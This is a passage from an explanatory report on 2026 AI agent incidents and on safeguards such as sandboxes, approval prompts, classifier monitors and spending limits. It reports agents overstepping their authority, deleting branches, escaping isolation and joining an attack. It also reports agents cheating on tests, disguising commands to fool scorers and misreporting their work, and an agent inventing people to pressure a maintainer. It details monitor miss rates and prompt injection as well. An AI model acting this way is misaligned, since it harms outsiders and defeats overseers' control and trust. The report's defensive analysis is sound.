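People missed several chances to stop the attack. Agents left their first unauthorised message on 12 May, and an OpenAI team noticed such activity later that month. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool also raised an alert on 27 June. In early July, OpenAI's security staff repaired the affected system after an outage, but their leaders didn't know about the messages or understand what they meant, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer.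 OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack only after another alert on 19 July, 68 days after the first message. Much of the necessary information had existed for weeks, but the people who could have acted on it didn't have all of it.

The investigation was only partly independent. Wijk and colleagues took no payment and saw more than a thousand unedited records. But they had six days at OpenAI's offices, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They did not examine whether OpenAI's planned repairs would work.

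A week later, a similar problem occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. We can't treat the 21% as an ordinary failure rate, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and some later agents found and reused what earlier ones had left behind.

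In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases the outcome depended on a person being alert.

The fourth case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. On 28 September, the company announced that it would not release the model. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model sometimes exceeded its authority without checking with the user and misreported what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing tasks and less likely to stop early. A user might notice this improvement long before noticing that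 the model exceeds its authority or misreports its work. Inaccurate reports are especially harmful to someone who supervises by checking results, since the agent's own account may be the first thing they read.

### The model, the harness and the test

Each of the three incidents involving real systems had several causes. The table separates the model's behavior from weaknesses in the harness and problems with the test or task.

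| Incident | Model | Harness | Test or task | Difference from ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | Broke an explicit instruction and worked around restrictions | Isolation had a weakness, and safeguards judged actions one at a time | The benchmark's instructions contradicted OpenAI's | Limited internal use of an unreleased model |
| Hugging Face breach | Cheated, and joined an attack it recognised as out of scope | Isolation failed, and nobody connected the early warnings | Many tasks were impossible | A hacking test with reduced safeguards, mostly with an internal model |
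| AISI's exercise | Deceived real people without any instruction to do so | Nothing monitored the runs live | Some instructions wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed | A hacking test with open internet access and the developers' safety filters switched off |

Repairing the tests would have helped, but it probably wouldn't have been enough. Some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had the information they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone, because it assumed that models with safety training wouldn't need the instruction. But OpenAI's long-running model broke an explicit instruction. Stronger isolation could have limited the Hugging Face agents to cheating on a test, which would have been a problem for OpenAI but not for another company.

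A firm can't use these incidents to estimate how often an agent will attack someone during ordinary programming. The agents had orders to hack something in two of the three cases, and AISI knows of no clear sign of similar behavior outside testing. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. Nobody can calculate a rate from that count either, because nobody knows how many runs went without incident or how many incidents went unnoticed.

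A milder form of the same fault occurs in everyday work. Anthropic's engineers have recorded Claude deleting shared repository branches after misreading an instruction, and attempting to change a live database. In both cases Claude was trying to help, but did more than the user had authorised.

### What safeguards can do, and what they cost

The most dependable protection is to keep an agent away from things it doesn't need, because this doesn't rely on the agent's judgment or a reviewer's attention. An agent with read-only access to a database can't delete it. But agents and users both tend to widen permissions. In one case at Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full control of the account, but auto mode blocked it. Users also write standing permissions to avoid interruptions, and 43% of those who use Claude Code from the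 command line have one so broad that it effectively lets the agent run anything. Narrow permissions save trouble only if somebody keeps adjusting them as the work changes.

Isolated environments, or sandboxes, limit the damage when permissions fail. AISI's sandbox protected the institute's own systems, but AISI had left the internet open so that agents could download tools, and the agents used that access to reach outsiders. OpenAI had blocked internet access in many of its tests but let agents install software through an internal service, which they misused to get out. Many programming tasks need outside software, so complete isolation would make them impossible. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but says it takes a lot of work to maintain, because somebody has to configure each new capability. CyberScoop reports that since the breach, OpenAI has decided to restrict network access in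 its tests and separate risky projects from the rest.

Approval makes more sense if the harness requires it only for irreversible actions. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by customers' agents, about 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, a run of 1,000 actions would need about eight approvals. A person has time to think about eight requests, but nobody has shown that they would. The testers in Anthropic's experiment missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. A request that describes the consequence ("this emails 4,000 customers") might work better than one that shows only the command, but the experiment didn't test that.

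The harness also has to identify irreversible actions correctly. Deleting a post, for example, doesn't fully reverse it if people have already read it. When OpenAI's long-running model published its results on GitHub, the company quickly withdrew them, but other researchers had already seen the method, and at least six later record-setting entries in the same competition cited it.

Much ordinary coding is nevertheless safe to delegate because the user can undo it. Auto mode lets Claude edit files inside the project without a check by its classifier, because the user can review the changes in version control and restore the earlier version. This requires almost nothing extra if the firm already uses version control. Version control can't undo sent emails, payments or leaked passwords, and it helps with faulty code only if somebody notices the fault before too much other work depends on it.

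Monitoring is meant to catch problems that permissions and isolation don't prevent. In an evaluation before the one with the paid testers, Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had exceeded its instructions, and blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" does not give permission to overwrite the project's history.

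A miss rate of 17% matters more when an agent keeps trying after being blocked. Auto mode returns to asking the user after three blocks in a row. If an agent tries three dangerous approaches and the classifier has an independent 17% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 43% (1 − 0.83³). The limit is still useful, because an agent with unlimited attempts would almost certainly get one through eventually.

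Judging each action separately also misses the kind of sequence that OpenAI described. OpenAI's newer monitor reads the whole run, but it uses more computing and sometimes interrupts harmless work. OpenAI made the first version cautious on purpose and has since been reducing the unnecessary interruptions. Monitors also need to raise the alarm quickly. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of the alert, but the agents' unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. OpenAI now aims to alert staff within 30 minutes, according to CyberScoop.

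A monitor depends on accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the records they studied, an agent had made one command look like another. These were small and obvious tests, and the agents meant to fool the automatic scorer rather than a person. The investigators saw no sign that agents had managed to alter the original records later. Still, a harness should keep its logs where the agent can't write to them.

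Nobody seems to have tested spending limits as a safety measure, but the Hugging Face breach provides some indirect evidence. Agents that used unusually large amounts of computing drove most of the incident, and activity fell sharply once many of the runs ended, including those of all the main coordinators. Lower limits might therefore have shortened the attack. But limits can have side effects. During the breach, agents looked for others with little budget left and persuaded them to sacrifice their runs in experiments for the group. A low limit also stops slow, legitimate work as readily as an attack. And a limit on each agent doesn't limit the total, so 1,200 agents that can each spend $100 can spend $120,000 together.

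### How much autonomy do these safeguards justify?

In its February study, Anthropic argued that models can already handle more autonomy than people give them. When Anthropic's own staff used Claude, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic also opposed requiring people to approve every action, because this would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. The later experiment with paid testers supports that objection.

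The first point is harder to establish. Anthropic compared Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon of nearly five hours with the much shorter periods that people let Claude run, but acknowledged that the two figures measure different things. The time horizon also doesn't measure how much damage a failure does. A model can be good enough to attempt a five-hour task and still be unsafe to leave alone with a live database. The study also came before the summer's incidents.

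Anthropic made auto mode the default on several Claude Code plans in August, and in October announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but says it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries most about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads. Anthropic had commissioned an outside company to try 72 such attacks ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Because the 720 attempts repeated the same 72 scenarios, the result is compatible with a success rate of up to about 4% for new scenarios of the same kind. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and would rather prevent agents from reaching data or tools that could cause harm.

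AISI's position is similar to his, and it now says that containment should not depend on a model choosing to respect its boundaries. OpenAI still develops agents that work for long periods, but its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra shows that it was willing to give up a more capable product when the model became less reliable at respecting its limits. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described this as a trade-off, since an agent that stops at every obstacle is safe but not very useful.

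Much of the disagreement about auto mode comes from comparing it with different alternatives. It is a clear improvement on switching off all the checks, but Anthropic says it is arguably worse than reading each command carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

The acceptable miss rate also depends on how much harm a miss can do. Suppose a firm's agents take a million actions a month, one in 10,000 is dangerous, and the classifier misses 11% of those. Eleven dangerous actions get through every month. If the agents work on copies of a repository, with no passwords and no access to customers, somebody might spend an hour restoring files after each miss. If they can access the customer database, one of the eleven misses could cost the firm more than the agents had saved it all year.
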